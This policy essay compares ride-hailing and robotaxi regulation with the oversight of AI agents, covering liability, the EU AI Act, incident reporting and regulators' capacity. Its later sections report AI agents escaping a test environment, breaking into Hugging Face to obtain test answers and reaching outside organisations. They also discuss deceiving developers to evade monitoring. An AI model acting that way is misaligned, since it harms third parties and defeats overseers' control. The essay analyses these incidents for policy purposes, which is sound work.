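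An average safety record can also hide a particular fault. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after its researchers published their study, so the results are weak evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction zones. The cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still need to stay off freeways until Waymo fixes that fault.

### Regulating before the industry becomes popular

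*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that states should welcome robotaxis but write more rules for them soon. Walker Smith and Wansley give two main reasons, the first of which is political. Most American households own a car, so taxing driving by the mile or enforcing traffic law automatically would anger millions of voters. A few robotaxi companies are easier to regulate, but only until the service becomes popular, a risk they illustrate with Uber and Lyft.

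The second reason is the risk of monopoly. A large fleet can offer shorter waits and spread its costs over more rides, so one company may come to dominate a city. Uber and Lyft cannot raise fares too far while passengers can take a bus or drive themselves. If people give up their cars and transit services shrink, a dominant robotaxi company could raise fares further.

To address these concerns, they propose that states let any qualified company enter the market, ban contracts that lock passengers in, and let people book competing services in one place. Fares should be transparent and should not depend on who the rider is. Companies should eventually have to keep enough cars for an emergency such as an evacuation. To limit pollution and congestion, they consider electric vehicle requirements, mileage taxes and congestion charges. But they warn that a tax on robotaxis alone could push people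 back into private cars, so states that can should charge every form of travel for the harm it causes. Bryant Walker Smith, one of the authors, is a consultant to the State of California.

Critics of regulation worry more about delay. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that the state issues permits slowly and that its officials meddle in technology. Industry representatives also oppose local control. Government Technology quoted the head of their trade association as saying that an earlier California bill could have forced companies to follow different rules in neighbouring cities.

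The crash data lends some support to the complaint about delay. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, then each month a permit office delays a safe expansion, people suffer injuries that it would have prevented. The CPUC took about 28 weeks to approve Waymo's last application, although the DMV had already cleared the cars for those roads.

This is a stronger argument against slow approvals than against permits. Because Waymo needed the DMV's permission to operate, the DMV could ban it from freeways within a week, and most of the service continued. The critics' case is also weaker against reporting rules, which need not delay a launch. Without those rules, outsiders would have had far less data to show that the cars are safe.

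## How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Most AI agents reach the public without anything like the permits that robotaxis need in California. In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025), Alondra Nelson treats ride-hailing as a warning about what can happen next. Nelson, a sociologist who once led the White House science office, wrote the essay for *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering.

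Nelson argues that some companies avoid or resist rules as a business strategy, and so does not accept that oversight is slow because of the pacing problem, the idea that technology changes faster than law. In this account, Uber helped cause the delay by claiming that its service was too new for existing rules. Nelson thinks AI companies now make the same claim, and that governments should reject it. Governments can apply existing laws immediately, write new ones where those fall short, and revise their rules often.

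### Testing Nelson's argument

Nelson calls gaps between deployment and oversight "deliberately engineered outcomes", and the California record partly supports the claim that companies caused the delay. Uber kept operating despite orders and fines, and after 2020 the companies' motions and appeals held up the trip data. But about half of the delay over data came from the commission's own decision in 2013 to let companies file confidentially.

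It is harder to show that AI companies are following the same strategy. Uber was a regulatory entrepreneur because UberX would have had to close or shrink in many cities if officials had fully enforced the law. An agent that compares prices or writes code could mostly keep operating under full enforcement, because no law reserves those tasks for licence holders. The comparison fits the training of AI models better. Nelson cites lawsuits in which writers, artists and media companies accuse AI companies of infringing their copyright. If the plaintiffs won, the companies might have to pay for much of their training material or stop using it, though Nelson acknowledges that the plaintiffs could lose.

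There is good evidence that existing law covers AI. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained how disability law applies to hiring software, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced cases against companies that used AI to deceive people. Courts and regulators have since made businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented, according to *Courts to Companies* (2026) by the payments news site PYMNTS. The consumer group Which? reports that Britain's competition authority has confirmed that consumer law covers AI agents used by retailers.

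How the law applies in a particular case is less clear. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability to consumers as a wide-open question, and the law firm Linklaters thinks it is too early for coherent guidance. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. President Biden's 2023 order committed the federal government to enforcing consumer protection law against harms from AI, but the Trump administration revoked the order in early 2025.

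The larger difficulty for Nelson's proposal is that California had legal authority over ride-hailing from the start, yet when its regulator told the companies to stop in 2012, they carried on. Applying existing law to agents would avoid years of argument about jurisdiction, but officials would still need a way to find out what agents are doing and a penalty that companies take seriously.

### Cars on a street and actions in software

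Ride-hailing cars were easy to find, but AI agents are harder to spot. An inspector in Portland could try to book a car, and even Greyball left a trace of repeated cancellations. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), OpenAI's first agent, Operator, came out in January 2025 and typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person does. A shop might not have known that an order from Operator was placed by software.

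Outsiders could also estimate ride-hailing trips from the car positions that the apps sent out, but agents produce no such public signal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, says there are no clear answers to basic questions such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. Its evidence of growing interest includes Google search terms and counts of academic papers. Researchers can give an agent a task and watch what it does, but they can't learn from this what millions of other people are asking it to do.

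Agents do have one advantage for oversight. Kolt points out that developers can make an agent keep a detailed record of everything it does, which is impractical with a human employee. Such records can therefore exist, as they did for ride-hailing trips, but outsiders need access to them. Kolt discusses proposals for logs of agents' actions and for identifiers that would show when an agent is involved in a transaction.

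### Why users struggle to supervise their agents

Regulators depend partly on complaints, so it matters whether users can tell when something has gone wrong. Kolt approaches this through economists' principal-agent problem. Someone who delegates a task usually knows less about how the work is going than whoever does it, and constant checking would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can easily measure the profit but can't easily tell whether the agent misled customers to earn it. The instruction doesn't specify what to sell or how to advertise, so the agent has to decide. The company that built the agent may have its own interests, such as using the user's confidential information to train new models. The agent may also pass work to other agents, and it is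 unclear whether those agents should report to the user or only to the agent that appointed them.

The usual ways of managing people do not work well for AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but money does not necessarily influence an AI agent, and it often fails because it lacks competence. Programming it to seek money for itself could create the conflict of interest that a bonus is supposed to remove. Close monitoring is expensive when the agent works much faster than a person. A second AI system could do the monitoring, but it might fail in the same ways.

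These problems make it hard to influence the software, but a regulator can still fine the company behind it, as California fined Uber. The regulator has little choice but to hold the company responsible, because under existing US law an agent that moves money cannot bear legal responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

Weak user supervision matters more for Kang's argument that launching first lets the public judge a service. Someone whose agent books a hotel may be delighted with its speed and never learn that a better room was available for less. Barry and Pollman make a similar, more general point that popularity is weaker evidence for changing a law when people lack the information to understand what they are giving up.

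### Place, growth and change

New York could suspend Uber's bases, and London could refuse it a licence, because its cars had to be in those cities. An AI agent's user, the computers that run the agent and the shop it buys from may be in three different countries, which leaves a city with little to license.

But governments can still regulate the businesses that agents deal with. A government could bar banks from processing payments from unregistered agents, much as New York made booking sites check hosts' registrations. Visa already has rules for registered agent providers, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*. Chargeflow sells software that helps merchants contest disputed payments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

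Agents can also spread faster than ride-hailing did. Uber had to recruit drivers in every new city, which gave some officials time to learn from what had happened elsewhere. A company with a popular chatbot can offer an agent to all its users on the same day.

AI agents also change faster than ride-hailing did. A ride in 2024 was much like a ride in 2013, so a rule about insurance did not quickly go out of date. But a safety test of one version of an agent may be a poor guide to the version that replaces it a few months later. To deal with this problem, Nelson recommends rules that governments can revise in numbered versions, as programmers do with software. Nelson's example is the framework for managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as version 1.0 in 2023. That framework is voluntary, however, and binding rules are harder to revise.

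### Shared responsibility

A ride-hailing trip usually involved a driver, an app company and an insurer. An agent's action can involve the AI model's developer, another company that built the agent, a business that offers it to customers, and the user. Kolt discusses this as the "many hands" problem. Each party can blame the others or the software for acting on its own.

European judges rejected Uber's claim to be only a technology company because Uber had so much control over fares and drivers. If liability for AI agents also depended on control, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Under that approach, a developer that had seen worrying test results and could have changed the design would find it hard to blame the user.

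### Can anyone switch an agent off?

A company that runs an agent on its own computers can shut it down for everyone at once, which is easier than stopping thousands of drivers. Officials may still hesitate to order this if businesses have come to depend on the agent, just as they hesitated to take ride-hailing away from passengers. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that people will set up agents and forget about them, leaving them like "space junk", with nobody knowing how to turn them off.

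Some developers let anyone download their trained models, and people can then use them to build agents that run on their own computers. Shutting down the developer's own service does not stop these agents. Users can remove the logs and ignore updates, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Independent researchers can study such models more easily, but regulators have no single company they can order to stop the agents.

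Ride-hailing has no equivalent to a downloaded AI model, because Uber always controlled its own network. File-sharing services such as Napster, Grokster, Kazaa and LimeWire, which ran into similar legal trouble, are a closer comparison. When an agent runs on a downloaded model, officials may have to rely on the banks, shops and other businesses that the agent needs to deal with.

### An agent buys the wrong ticket

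Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight for no more than $600, and the agent instead buys a nonrefundable ticket for $1,400. The evidence of what happened would end up in different places.

| Step | Who holds the record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction | The agent's provider, and the user if the app saves the conversation | The terms of the ticket |
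| The agent compares flights and chooses one | The agent's provider, and perhaps a separate model developer | A reliable explanation of the choice |
| The agent buys the ticket | The airline | The $600 limit and the request for a refundable fare |
| The payment goes through | The bank and the card network | What the user had authorised |
| The user disputes the charge | The bank | Proof of the original instruction |

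The provider may have a written trace of the agent's reasoning, but Kolt warns that such traces do not always reflect how the agent reached its decision. The payment looks normal to the bank, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

It is unclear who would bear the loss. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections as "murky". US payment rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and this customer authorised a purchase, but not the one the agent made. Chargeflow reports that regulators have not yet applied that test to agents. It also reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, while American Express gives cardholders some protection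 against agents' errors.

The user might have a better claim under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that users may be able to cancel a purchase an agent made in error if they had no way to prevent or correct the error, and that a company cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. The dispute would then depend on whether the agent showed the user a confirmation screen, and the agent's provider would hold the best evidence of that. *AI shopping agents*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, says that an agent in Britain could be engaging in a misleading commercial practice if it gets an instruction wrong and so causes a purchase the customer would not otherwise have made.

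Companies are working on a technical solution. Google's Agent Payments Protocol sets out how a customer's consent reaches the other businesses involved, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent stores that consent as evidence. Chargeflow reports that both went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in May 2026 to be developed jointly. A signed record linking the customer's instruction to the final purchase and payment would probably settle the dispute over this ticket.

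Uber held the request, the route and the fare together, so California needed access to only one company's records for each trip. To find out how often AI agents overspend, a regulator would need records from many providers, or would have to match agents' instructions with data from airlines and banks. But an agent company that refused to cooperate could not hide everything, because banks and airlines already answer to regulators, which could ask them for their part of the record.

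### Limits of the evidence

The best-known platform cases are a biased sample, because companies that changed the law became famous while many that failed did not. Suppose 100 companies launch in defiance of the law and 10 succeed. If all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures become famous, someone who studies only the famous cases will find a success rate of 67 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

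Napster and Aereo are among the failures people remember. The lawsuit against Napster brought it publicity and more users, but did not help it in court. Aereo lobbied Congress and the Federal Communications Commission before and after it lost its case. Both companies lost under copyright law, which is also at issue in the lawsuits over AI training data. On that issue, Napster and Aereo may be better guides than Uber, although the makers of video recorders won their copyright case.

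The dozens of state laws also provide fewer independent cases than they seem to, because Uber used similar methods in most American states and legislatures could copy each other.

Taxi regulation was also unusually easy to challenge. Barry and Pollman note that Uber added almost 12,000 cars in New York City in four years, nearly as many as the city had taxi medallions. Passengers had an obvious reason to oppose limits on the number of taxis. AI agents often come into conflict with laws on fraud, privacy and refunds, which protect the agents' own users. A company would probably find it harder to rally users against their right to a refund than against a shortage of taxis.

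The taxi comparison is stronger where agents do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Barry and Pollman report that the share of Americans in jobs requiring a licence rose from less than 5 percent in 1950 to more than 30 percent when they wrote in 2016. Some of those licences protect the public, but others mainly protect existing licence holders. An agent that did such work cheaply could win public support as Uber did.

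### Five predictions

The platform cases support five predictions about agents, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

1. Where a company needs no permit to launch an agent, binding rules written for that kind of agent will arrive only after it is in mass use. Shopping agents have not yet tested this. As of November 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain was written for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow. But it also cites a Visa survey in which only 23 percent of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle their payments, so mass use may still be some way off. A binding rule that took effect in a large market before many people used such agents would count against the prediction.

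2. Where companies hold most of the records, officials will lack information more often than legal authority. The prediction would look wrong if most enforcement cases failed because no law applied, or if regulators regularly obtained usable data within about a year of requiring it.

3. Where a company can appeal before it pays, large penalties will shrink in settlement. This prediction has the weakest support. It relies heavily on the reduction of Uber's $59 million fine, and most of the other settlements had no official starting figure for comparison. If companies usually paid close to the original amount within a year or two, that would count against it.

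4. Where agents face conflicting local rules, higher levels of government will displace lower ones. States took power over ride-hailing from cities, but agents have so little connection with any one city that the main American conflict is likely to be between the federal government and the states. It may also take longer, since national law is generally slower and more expensive to change. A federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further would be evidence against this prediction, as would many years in which different state rules survived side by side.

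5. Officials will have the most control where they can withhold a permission that the company needs. For agents, this is most likely in fields such as banking and medicine, which already require licences, and least likely for downloaded models. The prediction would fail if regulators without this power changed companies' behaviour as quickly and lastingly as those with it, or if licensing bodies repeatedly let companies continue unchanged after serious failures.

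## What regulators can see and do about AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach as the first known cyber incident that AI systems carried out on their own before their public release.

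Neither company needed a regulator's permission to run these tests. Officials' later actions are the best evidence so far of how much capacity they have to oversee agents.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates agents mainly through the general-purpose models that most of them run on. Nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* use OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A regulator with power over those three developers can therefore influence most widely used agents, including ones that other businesses build and sell.

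Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix a problem, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

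The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by how much computing was used to train them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what developers tell the AI Office about these models under the Act and a voluntary code of practice, which 24 developers have signed. A developer notifies the office when it expects a model in training to cross the computing threshold. It also explains how it will manage the risks and reports its test results by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The developer does not have to wait for approval before release, and the Commission can usually act only afterward. Waymo, by contrast, needed two permits before it could carry its first paying passenger in California.

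### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say this exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach, and both of the summer's incidents happened during tests.

The text of the Act gives the Commission two possible answers. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents ended up in a real company's live systems, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Second, the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who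 spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The second answer seems stronger, because a duty about development would mean little if it began only after development ended. But that answer is harder to apply to an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", which it defines as someone who puts a model on the market, so OpenAI could argue that it was not yet the provider of the unreleased model. It could also note that the breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties were already in force.

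Even if the Commission wins that argument, its power to restrict sales would do little about this kind of incident, because the developer could keep testing a model in its own offices even if European customers were barred from using it.

### Why the AI Act fits agents badly

*Regulating AI Agents* mainly criticizes the Act for regulating models and systems more than what agents do. An agent's risks depend heavily on where it works, which tools it has and what its user lets it do. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business. On the first attempt, in Anthropic's office, Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, and an inspector who had watched it only there might well have approved it. But at the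 headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

Most of the Act's rules for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems meant for one of eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Companies generally classify their own systems, but in a study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not settle the classification of nearly 40 percent. An agent that analyses leases, for example, is probably an ordinary office tool, but during a lawsuit it might do something close to weighing evidence for a court. The agent in the previous section that bought the wrong airline ticket falls into none of the eight areas. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

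The Act also spreads responsibility among several companies. The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor and stop it, but may leave some of these measures to the business that uses it. That business is closest to what the agent does, yet Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on it to put the measures in place. The builder may not know enough about the underlying model to explain its failures, because the model's developer does not have to disclose that much. A stop button helps only if someone recognises when to press it, and pressing it cannot undo a payment the agent has already made.

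Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which supervise high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment put the AI Office in charge when one company makes both the model and the system, which should help with agents that OpenAI sells under its own name. The division remains when another company builds an agent on OpenAI's model. If such an agent causes harm, the AI Office and authorities in several countries could be involved, each with part of the evidence.

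The criticism is persuasive about the Act but less so about European law as a whole, because consumer, contract and liability law also cover what agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves suggest looking to contract law, tort law and financial regulation. Regulating models is also more practical in one respect, because a few developers are easier to supervise than millions of separate uses.

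The EU AI Act only loosely fits the earlier prediction about timing. Europe had a binding law before many people used agents, but the Commission proposed it in 2021 with other kinds of AI in mind. The rules that would matter most for agents in sensitive jobs will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

### American law

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the Federal Trade Commission is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

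The subpoenas may get the FTC information that neither company has published, but it is less clear what law the companies would have broken. Consumer protection law mainly concerns how a business treats its customers, and Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer of either company. The FTC would have a clearer case if a company had promised the public safeguards that it did not have. Even then, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It can obtain an order, as it did against Uber in 2017, and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

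California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that California and New York base the heavier duties on who the developer is, which avoids classifying each system by its intended use. But these laws cover only large developers, and a small company can also release a dangerous agent.

Three proposals before Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

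| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the permits that California requires for robotaxis. But approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, which fits that case better, evaluators inside OpenAI might have learned of the breach directly, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its losses. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied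 until mid-2028.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most systematic source of public information about agents. Its researchers used AI systems to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that could carry out varied tasks with little supervision, were open to the public, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, thirteen automated work within businesses, and five operated a web browser, computer or phone. The researchers looked up 45 pieces of information about each agent in documents, websites and demonstrations available by the end of 2025.

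They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17 percent), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56 percent). Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model can miss problems that appear only when a company connects it to a browser or a bank account. Most of the agents also did not disclose by default to the people they dealt with that they were AI.

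The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Twenty-three percent responded, but only four companies made substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". The gap is most worrying for browser agents, which operate at the top two of five autonomy levels and give users few chances to intervene during a task, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

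A company with a blank entry may have tested its agent without publishing anything the researchers could find. The Index did not test the agents itself, so a company could score well by describing a weak safeguard in detail. It also left out agents that companies use only internally, so it would have had no entry for the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### Who has to report an incident?

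As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". To encourage reporting, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

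The difficulty is deciding what counts as "serious". The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It is not obvious which of these categories, if any, covers an agent breaking into a software company. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

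OpenAI reported that breach to the AI Office but did not formally report two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing serious to report, but the AI Office needs information to decide that for itself, and the public account of the RubyGems episode came from outside researchers. Similarly, California's DMV learned about the dragging in the Cruise crash from another agency.

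American state law is narrower. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and so do not apply to the Hugging Face breach. The fourth applies only if a model meets all of these conditions:

- It used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
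- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the breach arguably meets the second condition. The first is uncertain, because the agents may have used every available means to finish the task without trying to hide anything. The third is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A company therefore has to judge whether an event points to a catastrophe before officials have the information needed to check its judgement. Even when a company must report an event, it has to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

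Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose security failures. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, and agencies with the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events. Broader duties could backfire, though, because a company that has to report only what its tests reveal has a reason to test less. They suggest setting minimum testing requirements and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports.

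So far, the incidents mostly support the prediction that officials would lack information more often than they would lack legal authority. The American cases complicate that prediction. State officials lack information partly because no law clearly requires companies to supply it.

### Staff and pay

The EU's AI Office employed 125 people in late 2025, short of its goal of 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and only two of the office's six units work on enforcing the rules for agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to carry out the Act as a whole. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI mainly for the risks of agents, had 30 staff for that narrower task.

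Pay makes the gap hard to close. The table gives Gardhouse and colleagues' pay figures for senior technical staff at the public bodies and AI companies. The figures for METR cover technical staff such as research engineers.

| Employer | Yearly base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some above 724,000 |

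The lowest salary at the British institute is above the highest at the EU office, so competition from AI companies cannot fully explain the EU office's unfilled posts. These figures probably overstate the difference in take-home pay, because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities have also left posts there unfilled, including senior ones.

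The AI Office has some help from a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 and which has since suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. But in late November, almost four months after gaining the power to evaluate models, the office was still looking for experts to advise it on evaluating the riskiest ones, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It is also unclear how the office will get the computing power for such tests, while the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

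The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. That access depended on the companies' consent.

### What a public body can measure

The UK AI Security Institute shows what skilled public staff can do with such access. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

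The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had also tested earlier models, so it could measure how quickly models were improving. In April, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. A government relying on companies' announcements would find this comparison much harder, because each company can choose its own tests.

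These tests measure how well a model can attack a network when asked, but not how often it would attack one when nobody wanted it to. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the institute's hardest network, yet it was one of the two models that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Regulators therefore need reports of what agents do in practice as well as test results, just as California needs crash reports from robotaxis that have already passed their tests.

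### From a request to a fine

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they guarded against theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Companies must answer such requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second demand and then fine it for failing to reply.

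In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had begun examining the summer's incidents. Constantin reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

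The Commission had received replies by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

By then 136 days had passed since OpenAI acknowledged the breach, whereas the California DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of the 136 days and was using them for the first time. The Commission also got answers much faster than San Francisco got its trip data. If the replies turn out to be complete, they will be evidence against the prediction that officials struggle to get usable information within a year of requiring it.

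The prediction that large penalties shrink in settlement has not been tested yet, because the Commission has not fined anyone under these rules. The Act does leave room for settlements. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, but the court may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it, which gives companies some reason not to appeal automatically.

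The deterrence formula from the section on fines gives a rough idea of what the maximum penalty is worth. With the same inputs as before (an even chance of a penalty, payment after three years and a 10 percent discount rate), the expected cost as a share of the company's yearly turnover is:

0.5 × 3% ÷ 1.1³ ≈ 1.1%

That is about four days' sales. The fine alone would not deter a company that could earn more than that in extra profit by skipping a safety step and releasing a model early. As before, the chance and the delay are invented.

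Losing the European market would hurt a large developer much more, but a threat by the Commission to withdraw a popular model would be hard to believe, like the threat to suspend Uber's permits. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model, much as the California DMV banned Waymo only from freeways. For example, the Commission might let a model answer questions but bar it from acting as an agent until the developer fixed a fault.

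### Utah's staged permission

Doctors need a licence to prescribe medicine, so a company that wants an AI system to do the job has to ask first. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and supervision loosens in stages:

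| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Suppose that the system makes serious mistakes independently and at a constant rate, and that physicians catch all of them. If physicians find none among the first 100 patients, Utah can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. But a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of not appearing among the first 500. The weekly sample is therefore important, because rare faults may appear only after close supervision ends.

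The stages depend on the number of patients rather than time. An AI system can see patients quickly, so it might get through the first 100 before side effects that take weeks to develop appear. A minimum period for each stage would deal with this. The risk is modest for acne creams, which is a good reason to start with them.

Utah's pilot fits the prediction that officials have the most control where a company needs their permission. It is also unusual because the rules for this kind of agent came before mass use. The state could set conditions without banning the service or waiting for complaints, and it will get information as the pilot goes on. The same method would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent, because no single licensing body covers everything it might do, such as booking a flight, writing software and answering a medical question.

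### Registering agents

Registration would be a less demanding form of permission that governments could withhold. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that American law requires the registration of cars, pesticides and medical devices, but has no such requirement specifically for AI. China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed a register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government each model's size, how much computing and data they had used to train it, where the data came from, what tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. Models would not have to meet any safety standard, so registration need not delay a release for long. The government would keep the information confidential, which would avoid the kind of dispute over publication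 that held up California's trip data, but outside researchers could not use the register to check the government's work.

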